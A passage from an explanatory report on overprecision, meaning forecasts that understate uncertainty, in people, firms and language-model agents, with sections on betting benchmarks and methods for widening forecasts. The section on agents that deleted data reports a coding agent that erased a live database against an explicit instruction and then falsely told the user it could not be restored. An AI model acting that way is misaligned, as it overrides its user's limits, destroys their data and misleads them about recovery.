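where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve with that probability below it.

Suppose demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and a copy sells for $12. If each copy costs the seller $3, the best order is 120 copies, and if it costs $9, the best order is 80. A seller who believes the standard deviation is 15 will order 110 and 90 instead. This seller risks too many unsold copies when the profit per copy is low and is too cautious when it is high. *The overconfident newsvendor* (2017) derives the same reversal and shows that the error in the order is proportional to the degree of overprecision.

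The mistake costs about $7 a day in both cases, which is 0.9% of expected profit when copies are cheap and 3.8% when they are expensive. Sellers might keep making errors this small because they barely notice them.

People in experiments do order too close to the average, but they might do so without any false belief about demand, for instance by starting from the average and adjusting too little. *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders* (Ren and Croson, 2013) measured how uncertain people were and found that overprecision explained almost a third of the ordering errors. In a second experiment, a randomly assigned treatment that reduced overprecision also reduced the errors. This is better evidence of cause than the survey of finance chiefs, but overprecision still doesn't explain most of the ordering error. The pull towards the average may also fade with practice, according to research by the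 economist Cary Deck described in Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*.

*Overconfident Competing Newsvendors* finds that underestimating risk always lowers the expected profit of a seller with no rivals, but can help sellers that compete by keeping goods in stock. These sellers can end up overstocked because each tries to win customers who find the other out of stock. Underestimating risk can offset this by leading them to order less of high-margin goods.

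### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to bankruptcy in 1998. In many of its trades, it bought one security and sold short a similar, more expensive one, expecting the two prices to converge. According to a 1999 report by the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the fund started 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and at the end of August held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its starting capital.

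Russia defaulted on domestic debt in August, and investors around the world moved into safer assets that were easier to sell. Many of the price gaps widened, and the fund lost about $1.8 billion that month. In September, 14 financial firms invested $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

In *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (2000), the finance scholar Philippe Jorion concluded that the fund had severely underestimated its risk, partly because it relied on a short stretch of recent history. The fund expected daily changes in its value to have a standard deviation of about $45 million. If days are independent, that is about $206 million over a month of 21 trading days, so the August loss was more than eight standard deviations. The fund also used the same estimated variances and correlations to choose its positions and to measure their risk. This is the optimizer's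 curse applied to variance, because a search for trades that look safe favours those whose risk is underestimated.

Paired trades are especially sensitive to errors in correlation. If two securities each have standard deviation *s* and their correlation is *ρ*, the variance of the gap between them is 2*s*²(1 − *ρ*). A fall in the correlation from 0.99 to 0.95 multiplies this variance by five, even if neither security becomes more volatile. Correlations between separate trades can also rise suddenly in a crisis, as Ziemba and MacLean warned.

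Borrowing made these errors far more dangerous. With assets worth 25 times its capital, the fund would lose all of that capital if the assets fell 4%, whereas an investor with no debt would lose 4%. Narrow forecasts also make heavy borrowing look safe.

The fund lost more because other firms held similar positions and sold at the same time, pushing prices further against it, and because its own positions were too large to sell quickly. A better estimate of past volatility wouldn't have captured this danger, which came partly from how much the fund and its imitators had come to own. The case shows how understated variance and borrowing can combine, but it involves a single fund that became famous because it failed, and nobody can say what share of the losses each factor caused.

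### When people are not overprecise, or not reckless

People can appear too certain or not certain enough depending on how researchers ask about their uncertainty. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked 446 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs. On average, participants gave themselves a 66% chance of being within ten pounds, but they were right 36% of the time. In a second study, people stated 50% intervals for similar weights and for numbered balls drawn at random. These intervals were too wide, containing the true weight 69% of the time and the ball's number 66% of the time.

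Moore and Schatz cite earlier evidence that people make 50% intervals about as wide as 98% intervals. If so, a person can look underprecise or overprecise depending on which percentage the researcher asks for. *Wide of the Mark* likewise found that people's distributions for chance events with known probabilities were too wide. Some of the finance chiefs' apparent overprecision might therefore reflect difficulty in stating an 80% interval. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, since their errors on a compound-growth question weren't significantly related to the width of their intervals.

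Some people also leave large margins. Xiao and Fukuda used travellers' stated choices of departure time to estimate how they perceive variable travel times, and found the travellers mostly pessimistic. This is the opposite of the mistake that makes people miss flights. However, stated choices may differ from what people do when they travel.

Evidence from investors is mixed. Bosch-Rosa, Kassner and Ahrens, in *Overconfidence and the Political and Financial Behavior of a Representative Sample*, found that people who were too confident in their judgement held less diversified portfolios, as theory predicts for an agent with a fixed budget. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions*, asked 402 Americans to forecast the one-week price change of 25 large US shares by choosing one of five ranges. Overconfident people chose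 the extreme ranges more often, but the link was not significant when the researchers measured overconfidence relative to other people. High confidence was associated with less diversified investments only among women.

The forecasting task was a weak test of recklessness. Participants won $1 per correct forecast, and each extreme range had occurred in 19% of past weeks, compared with 22% for the middle range. Choosing an extreme range instead of the middle one for all 25 shares would reduce expected winnings only from $5.50 to $4.75. Filiz and colleagues also focused on confidence and success rates, which combine errors in the mean with errors in the variance.

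### From people to artificial agents

The size of the effect in firms is a poor guide to its size in a machine. An investor who followed the Kelly rule and believed the finance chiefs' standard deviation of 5.5%, when the true figure was 17.1%, would stake almost ten times too much. The company accounts show no effect close to that size. Executives answer to boards and lenders, and may not use their stated ranges when they make decisions. An artificial planner that sets its stakes directly from its predictive distribution would lack these buffers unless a designer added them. A planner that maximises only the average payoff might not respond to the variance at all.

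The direction of the error carries over better, because the newsvendor formula applies to any agent with the same payoff and beliefs. A warehouse program that understates the variance of demand will order too little of a high-margin product and too much of a low-margin one, as a person would. A program that starts with a strong belief in a small variance could also learn slowly, as the finance chiefs did. But a program that makes thousands of forecasts a day can check its coverage much sooner than an executive who learns the result of each forecast a year later.

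Some human overprecision has social causes. In the article that Curry reproduces, Mannes and Moore describe an experiment in which people preferred to buy advice from sellers who sounded more confident, even when the sellers were equally accurate. As the sellers competed, they became more confident without becoming more accurate. Training an artificial agent on people's ratings could have the same effect if the raters reward certainty and don't check whether the agent's predictions come true.

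## Observations of language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and it becomes an agent when software lets it search, run commands or spend money. Researchers can measure its overprecision directly only by asking it for a range of likely values, as economists asked the finance chiefs. They can also ask how likely it is to succeed at a task, or watch what it does. These measurements can disagree, because an agent may state a narrow range but act cautiously, or state sensible odds and then stake almost everything by accident.

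### Ranges that miss the answer

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from a school science competition. A typical question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is a power of ten, in this case 10¹³. The 99% confidence intervals of three small commercial models contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. The intervals from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

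To explain this, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its own distribution. On each query it perceives a slice containing a share *β* of the probability, at a random position, and treats that slice as the whole. If it reports the middle 1 − *α* of the slice, its interval contains this share of the full distribution:

*β*(1 − *α*)

With *β* = 0.65, coverage is 58.5% for a 90% interval and 64% for a 99% interval, so it barely rises and can't exceed 65%. The theory also implies that a researcher can recover the full distribution's 90% interval, whatever *β* is, by asking the model many times and taking the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. This doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes on every query, just as averaging doesn't remove an error that a whole ensemble shares. The flat coverage doesn't prove the theory, since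 a model that gave much the same range at every confidence level would produce the same result.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal probabilities reflect more uncertainty than its stated intervals do. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned to possible answers, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. They also used conformal prediction, which widens intervals according to past errors, to bring coverage close to the stated levels. A score that penalises both width and misses improved by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals.

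Larger, newer models have better coverage, but it is still too low. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities later reported in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search older articles before giving a 90% interval. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

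If those intervals were centred correctly and errors followed a bell curve, the models would be understating the variance by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.6. A Kelly investor who understated variance by a factor of 1.7 would get about half the maximum growth rate, and one who understated it by a factor of 3.6 would do worse than holding cash.

In a separate test of three models, Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage fell further short of the stated confidence level as they raised that level from 80% to 95%. This makes safety margins less reliable, because they depend on the tails of the distribution. GPT-5.4's coverage also fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level.

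Intervals can also have low coverage because they are centred on the wrong value. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for 95% intervals on population statistics and found coverage between 9% and 44%. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Letting the models reason for longer made their intervals wider but didn't significantly improve coverage.

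Even a very wide range can miss the true result. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' true confidence intervals, but the median model's coverage was only 14%. The ranges were wider than the algorithms' own variation required, but still too narrow to account for the models' errors in predicting where the results would fall.

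In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions whose true probabilities could be calculated from US life tables. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For guesses within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident on easier versions of the question.

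These models seem to have adjusted too little for the distance. A distribution centred on the same guess but too narrow would instead have given too high a chance at every distance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models. Their average stated chance was 53.5%, against a true figure of 54.2%, while the chat models' average was 66.5%, against a true figure of 52.8%.

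### Estimates of success that are too high

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. In a further version, the reviewer had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The average estimates were as follows:

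| Model | Actual success | Estimate before work | Estimate after review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

An estimate can be much too high without implying too little variance. Giving every task a 61% chance of success implies a variance of 0.238, more than the 0.197 implied by the true rate of 27%. Claude's average error is therefore better described as optimism than as overprecision. Gemini's 99% estimate before starting is both optimistic and overprecise, since it implies a variance of 0.01 when the true rate implies 0.17.

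Looking for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failing one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would discard the new information and gave the patch 25%.

The instruction, however, lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by statistically adjusting GPT's ordinary estimates. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

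Doubts that arose during the work also did not predict failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed. An agent that gave up whenever its estimate dropped would therefore abandon many attempts that were going to succeed.

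The same model can be better calibrated on other tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's error was 14 points on that benchmark, compared with 37 when it reviewed code, and the newer Opus 4.6's error on the benchmark was 7 points. But Opus 4.5 was right on 75% of the benchmark's items, so its lower error there than in code review may partly reflect easier questions.

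Training may cause some of the overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that training six open-weight models as chat assistants made their calibration worse. The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user supplied it, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how confidence was measured.

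Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work finding that reward models, which score answers during this training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. This resembles the experiment in which people preferred to buy advice from confident sellers. In a smaller test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT and Gemini both overestimated how often patches would succeed, whichever model had written them. GPT was 23 points more confident in its own patches than in Gemini's, but Gemini was 19 points more confident in GPT's patches than in its own, so a bias toward their own work doesn't explain the coding results.

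### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state, at every step, the chance that its whole attempt would succeed. Let *c* be the stated chance and *Y* the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The part of the reward that trains calibration is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². If the true chance is *p*, its average is

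1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

which is highest when *c* = *p*, so the agent does best by stating the true chance. With rewards of this kind, the calibration error in simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could recognise them from its first step. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising likely failures lets an agent decline a task or hand it to a person, but gives little warning that a particular attempt is going wrong. In tests on recorded attempts, a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did at least as well in two of three environments.

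Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a forecast based on the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

Lin and colleagues point out that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60% if the steps are independent, but 95% if they always succeed or fail together. An agent that wrongly assumes independence in the second case is too pessimistic, the opposite of the delivery robot's mistake on the ice.

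### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* tests what agents do with their forecasts. Five models each went through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times, betting simulated money. They had past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write their own prediction programs. They had to bet on every matchday, but a penny was enough. The goal was to maximise the long-run growth of their money, as in Kelly staking.

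| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8% | +34% | −33% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | +22% | −45% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −52% | −14% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66% | +34% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −90% | −78% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

The researchers concluded that the losses came mainly from bad prediction, though bad staking often made them worse. They measured accuracy by log loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual result. At fair odds, a Kelly bettor's growth per bet equals the market's log loss minus the bettor's own. All five models had log losses 0.016 to 0.080 higher than the market's. Full Kelly staking on their probabilities would therefore have lost money even at fair odds, and the bookmakers' actual odds included a margin of about 5%.

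In one Claude run, the agent's program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied 12.5%. At those odds, the full Kelly stake is 32% of the bankroll for a 40.1% chance and nothing for a 12.5% chance. The agent bet a quarter of the larger Kelly stake, £17 of its £220, and lost.

This was mainly an error in the mean, since a 40% chance implies a larger variance than a 12.5% chance. But the agent also treated the 40% estimate as more reliable than it was. Its program had little recent data on promoted teams, and an agent that bets where it disagrees most with the market tends to bet on its own worst errors, as in the optimizer's curse. In several runs, Claude recognized in its reasoning that such forecasts were implausible, but the agent followed the program anyway.

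In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when betting, and in nine it had no principled rule for the size of its bets. In one Kimi run, the agent wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly amount but kept producing badly formatted commands. One of those commands accidentally placed 98% of its money on a single match, which a wider forecast would not have prevented.

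Cautious staking could make up for very bad forecasts. In Claude's best run, a test on past data showed a return of 9,858% because information about the results had leaked into the prediction program. The agent still bet only a quarter of the Kelly amount, capped at 8% of its bankroll, and finished the season 21.5% ahead. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent found that its log loss of 0.974 was slightly worse than the market's 0.971, so it bet a penny on 60% of matchdays.

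One season can't establish a precise ranking. When the researchers resampled Claude's daily results, about a third of the simulated seasons made a profit. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, who had a week to build a model, made 5.1% from only 39 bets. The person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money.

### Betting on the 2026 World Cup

Newer models did better in a more forgiving test. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four agents forecast all 104 matches shortly before each was played, so the agents couldn't have learned the results in training. For each match, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. This limit prevented the bankruptcies that occurred in *KellyBench*.

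In the World Cup study, Grok gained 10.3% on the money it staked, GPT-5.5 gained 8.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 3.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 18.1%. The agents' probabilities stayed close to the market's, and they agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost 66% on average in the league season, so the design of the test affects the results.

Claude bet against the market's favoured result 58% of the time and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. Grok almost always bet on the favourite. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, so betting $100 on every favourite would have gained 10%. Grok's return was similar, so it isn't evidence of special skill.

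Unlike the coding agents, all four agents were underconfident about the results they thought most likely. Claude and GPT-5.5, whose confidence was furthest below their accuracy, staked about $1,500 each over the tournament. Grok staked $6,305 and Gemini $8,660. This fits the idea that less confident agents bet less, but four agents that differ in many other ways are too few to establish that low confidence caused the smaller stakes.

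Ding and colleagues also measured the correlation between each agent's stakes and its stated confidence, which was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and −0.20 for Claude. But a good bettor also considers the odds, because a team with a 70% chance of winning is a bad bet if the odds imply 75%. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with its claimed advantage over the market.

### Agents that deleted data

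In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked after a query returned no data. It also told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the database.

Nobody recorded what the agent expected before it deleted the data. The agent explained its actions only afterwards, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any access to what caused its behaviour. The only forecast anyone could check was the agent's claim that recovery was impossible, which was too certain but also too pessimistic.

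In the same month, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files while using Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. He had asked it to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. If the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can rename the file to the folder's name instead of moving it, so each file overwrote the one before.

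The commands in this case reveal more about what the agent expected, because the agent acted as though the folder certainly existed and didn't take a moment to list the directory. But the commands don't show whether it was wrongly certain that the folder existed or never considered the question.

### Do narrower predictions make these agents bolder?

None of these studies measures both how wide an agent's predictions are and how boldly it acts in the same task. In the interval tests, the models don't act on their intervals. The betting studies record actions, but their forecasts are probabilities of single results, which can't show whether an error is in the mean or the variance. None of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

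A designer can build in the link between an agent's uncertainty estimate and its actions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes an agent that must ask the user for clarification when its stated uncertainty about the request passes a threshold. If such an agent understates that uncertainty, it will ask too rarely. When the software doesn't enforce a rule, the link may be weak, as it was in the seven betting runs where the agents never used their own staking code.

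A direct test could adapt the temperature-guessing experiment that was done with people. Researchers would ask agents for 90% intervals, then have them choose safety margins, with payoffs set so that the best margin depends on the spread. They would show a random half of the agents how often their earlier intervals had missed. If those agents then stated wider intervals and also chose larger margins, this would be evidence that their stated uncertainty affects their actions. If only the intervals widened, correcting an agent's forecasts would not be enough to make it more careful.

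## Trials of widening the predicted distribution

The most direct remedy for overly narrow forecasts is to widen them before planning. The simplest method, variance inflation, multiplies the predicted standard deviations by a factor based on past errors. Other methods change the shape of the forecast or produce intervals with guaranteed coverage. These methods often improved forecasts in trials, but a wider forecast doesn't always lead to a safer plan, and in one important case widening hides the danger.

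### Estimating how much to widen

To estimate the inflation factor, a designer collects the agent's past forecasts and their outcomes. The designer divides each error by the standard deviation predicted for it, squares the results and averages them. If the forecasts have the right width, the average is about 1. An average of 4 means errors were typically twice as large as predicted, so the designer doubles the standard deviations.

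Suppose a robot predicted a standard deviation of 2 minutes for each of five trips, and its errors were 6, −6, 2, −2 and 0 minutes. Dividing each error by 2 gives ratios of 3, −3, 1, −1 and 0. Their squares average 4, so the widening factor is √4 = 2. Five trips are too few for a reliable estimate. With *n* independent errors from a bell curve, the factor's standard error is about 1/√(2*n*) of its size, which is 32% for five trips and 10% for fifty. The designer should correct any consistent bias in the mean before calculating the factor, because bias also raises the average square, and widening the forecast would leave it centred in the wrong place.

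Using one factor for every action can leave a bad choice unchanged. The delivery robot predicted a standard deviation of 2 minutes for the icy route, where the true value was 8, and correctly predicted 1 minute for the dry route. If half of its past trips were on each route, the squared ratios of true to predicted standard deviation average (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, and the factor is the square root of that, 2.9. With a deadline of 32 minutes, the widened forecasts give a 9% chance of being late on the icy route and 25% on the dry route. The robot still takes the icy route, although the real chances are 16% and 2.3%. It needs a factor of 4 for the icy route and 1 for the dry route, and it has no past errors from which to estimate a factor for a route it has never tried.

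Long plans need a separate widening factor for each number of steps ahead, because persistent errors add up. In the robot world model that *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* examines, only 4.6% of errors 100 steps ahead were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated bell curve. If the errors followed a bell curve, the predicted standard deviations were about 17 times too small. The predictions were too narrow partly because the software started every network in the ensemble from the same average prediction at each step, which stopped the networks from drifting apart. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the share of errors within one predicted standard deviation to 33%.

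Rescaling the predicted distribution by a separate factor at each horizon restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. The factors were fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth. A factor chosen to fit the middle of a distribution can therefore still give the wrong safety margin.

### Recalibration by quantiles

Recalibration can correct the shape of a forecast as well as its width. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to world models as follows:

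1. Set aside some past cases that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, find the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below the actual one.
3. For each probability *p*, find the share of cases in which the number from step 2 was *p* or less.
4. Fit a rising curve *R* to these shares.
5. In new forecasts, replace each cumulative probability *p* with *R*(*p*).

The delivery robot predicts a 5% chance that an icy trip will take 20.7 minutes or less, but 34% of real icy trips are that short, so *R*(0.05) is 0.34. The correction is harder in the tails. In reality, 5% of icy trips take 10.8 minutes or less, but the robot gives trips that short a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. When a forecast is this narrow, it makes sense to widen it before fitting the curve *R*.

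With enough data, the corrected probabilities match observed frequencies, averaged over cases like those set aside. Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the right average value for a fixed policy. But a planner has to compare actions, and a calibrated model may not distinguish the better ones. Suppose half of the shortcuts are always clear and the other half are clear 60% of the time. A model that gives every shortcut an 80% chance of being clear is calibrated, but the robot can't use it to choose between them.

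### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage even with a limited number of cases and a poor model. To make a 90% interval, a designer might set aside 99 past cases, divide the size of each error by its predicted standard deviation, and sort the ratios. The 90th smallest ratio is the number of predicted standard deviations that the next interval extends on either side of the forecast. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the outcome inside the interval.

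With *n* cases and a target coverage of 1 − *α*, the designer uses the ratio ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. A 99.9% interval needs at least 999 cases, because with fewer the rank exceeds *n* and only an infinitely wide interval has guaranteed coverage.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This was reasonable when researchers used the method to correct language models' intervals on the FermiEval questions, since a model's answer didn't affect which question came next. A planner, however, uses its forecasts to choose where to go, so they affect which cases it meets next. The guarantee also applies only to coverage averaged over all cases. 90% intervals could contain every outcome in the familiar situations that make up 90% of the data and none in the rest. If the planner then seeks out only the unfamiliar situations,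 coverage falls to zero. *Towards Safe World Models* advises checking uncertainty estimates in the unusual conditions where the planner will rely on them.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how correcting the intervals can make the correction out of date, because new safety margins change an agent's path and therefore the errors it meets next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this by setting the next policy's safety radius to the radius that the latest data require, plus an upper limit on how much the change of policy could increase the required radius. The guarantee holds only if the designer can find such a limit, which is easier when the policy changes in small steps.

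### Covariance inflation in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have widened their forecasts in this way for decades. They run an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting points and correct it with each new set of measurements. Like a Kalman filter, this system can diverge if its spread is too small. Anderson and Anderson (1999) prevent this in *A Monte Carlo Implementation of the Nonlinear Filtering Problem* by multiplying the ensemble's variances and covariances by a factor above 1, which they choose by trial and error.

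One trial tested a variant of the filter on a chaotic system with three variables, using 40 ensemble members and noisy measurements every 50 time steps. This variant centres a small bell curve on each member, and a factor sets each curve's covariance as a fraction of the whole ensemble's. When the factor was below about 0.1, the estimate could lose the true state completely, with an error as large as the difference between two states picked at random. The error was smallest at about 0.15 and rose again at higher values, as the filter made less use of its own forecast.

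Anderson and Anderson also recorded where the true value ranked among the 40 members. In a calibrated ensemble, all 41 ranks are equally likely. When the factor was small, the true value almost always fell outside the ensemble's range. At 0.15, the factor that gave the best estimates, a statistical test found no clear departure from calibration.

In a single correction, a predicted distribution that is too wide can do as much harm as one that is too narrow. Suppose the forecast and the measurement both have an error variance of 4. The best estimate gives them equal weight and has an error variance of 2. A filter that uses a forecast variance of 1 gives the measurement a weight of 0.2, and one that uses 16 gives it a weight of 0.8. Both end up with an error variance of 2.72. Over many cycles, a distribution that is too narrow is more dangerous because the filter can diverge, while a filter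 with a very wide distribution follows the measurements.

*Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) reports that weather centres typically multiply the ensemble's spread by a factor of 1.01 to 1.10. *Spatially and temporally varying adaptive covariance inflation for ensemble filters* replaces the single factor with one that varies by place and time. Other systems restore part of the spread that the ensemble had before each correction. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) uses two such methods and finds the filter stable over a wide range of settings.

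The best setting depends on the model. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) ran a 20-member ensemble of a machine-learning weather model for two simulated years. With one method, restoring 90% of the earlier differences between members gave the best result and brought the spread closest to the actual error. Physics-based models behave differently, so forecasters can't simply reuse the settings from those models.

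*CAR-EnKF* (2026) argues that for linear measurements, inflation is a practical safeguard but isn't mathematically necessary. If the ensemble and the noise come from the true distributions, the forecast covariance needs no widening. In practice, inflation compensates for problems such as a flawed model or a small ensemble. These trials support inflation as a way to keep estimates accurate, but they don't test how it affects an agent's choice of actions.

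### Recalibrated models in planning

Malik and colleagues did test decisions. In one experiment, an agent ordered perishable goods for a supermarket chain in Ecuador, using past sales of the 100 best-selling items. Each day it compared 5,000 random order plans for the next five days and carried out the first step of the best one. The aim was to minimise the sum of wasted units and unmet demand. The researchers compared it with a simple rule that stocked 1.5 times the expected demand:

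| Method | Units wasted | Unmet demand | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Recalibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. The agent had kept too little stock with the original model. Narrow forecasts would cause this if spare stock costs little, as it does when goods last several days. But recalibration can move the centre of a forecast as well as its edges, so the gain may have come partly from a higher estimate of demand.

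In another experiment, an agent repeatedly chose the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Recalibration made no meaningful difference on two artificial tasks, one of which fitted the agent's linear model exactly. On four real datasets, where the linear model was probably wrong, it raised the total reward. The largest gain was from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200.

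Malik and colleagues also recalibrated a version of PETS, the ensemble planner, on three simulated control tasks. On the half-cheetah, the recalibrated planner came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, using half as much data as the previous leading method. On the cart and pendulum, recalibration tightened the uncertainty bounds and made the predictions more accurate, so the results support calibration but don't show that widening alone improves plans. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a miscalibrated model can still work well if it ranks the available actions correctly.

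More recently, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied calibration to video generation in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*. Their model predicts what a robot's camera will see if the robot takes given actions. For each small patch of each frame, it also estimates the probability that its error is below a chosen threshold. Training uses scores that are best on average when the estimated probability matches the true one.

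The model's confidence was well calibrated on test videos from the same dataset, and it marked some of its mistakes as uncertain, such as a carrot that appeared from nowhere. Mei and colleagues also ran 50 real robot trials under unfamiliar conditions. In examples from these trials, the model became less certain as the robot approached a strange background object, and as the predicted video got worse under new lighting. But the theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in training. The main experiments test calibration, interpretability and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not whether a robot makes better decisions. A planner would also need a rule for estimating risk from uncertainty in different parts of the video, since uncertainty about the background matters less than uncertainty about the gripper.

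### Thompson sampling

In some learning methods, such as Thompson sampling, widening an agent's beliefs makes it explore more. In each round, the agent randomly draws a possible average reward for each option from its beliefs, then takes the option with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes tries an option that looks poor, in case its estimate is wrong.

If its beliefs are too narrow, the agent can get stuck on a bad choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 on average, but after some bad luck the agent estimates the second at −1. If it believes the standard deviation of this estimate is 1, it has a 16% chance each round of drawing a value above zero, so it will try the option again after about six rounds on average. At a standard deviation of 0.5 this takes about 44 rounds, and at 0.25 about 32,000. The estimate doesn't improve in the meantime, because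 the agent sees rewards only for the options it takes.

In linear Thompson sampling, each option has *d* features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so errors in many weights can add up. Suppose each weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If an option's feature vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector of errors, the agent misjudges the option's value by about √*d*, but the random draw moves that value by a standard deviation of only 1. With 100 weights, the agent would need a draw about ten standard deviations from its estimate to offset the error.

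Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, prove that such failures can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with *d*. In one of their examples, the agent fails because it assumes that noiseless rewards are noisy, so it pulls its first estimates too far towards zero. It then picks the better-looking option from each of many pairs and observes it again, which raises that option's estimate on average and leaves the other's unchanged. The sum of the two estimates ends up too high, by 0.054 on average if the true weights have a standard deviation of 1. These errors add up across the pairs, so an option whose reward is the negative of all the pairs combined looks much worse than it is.

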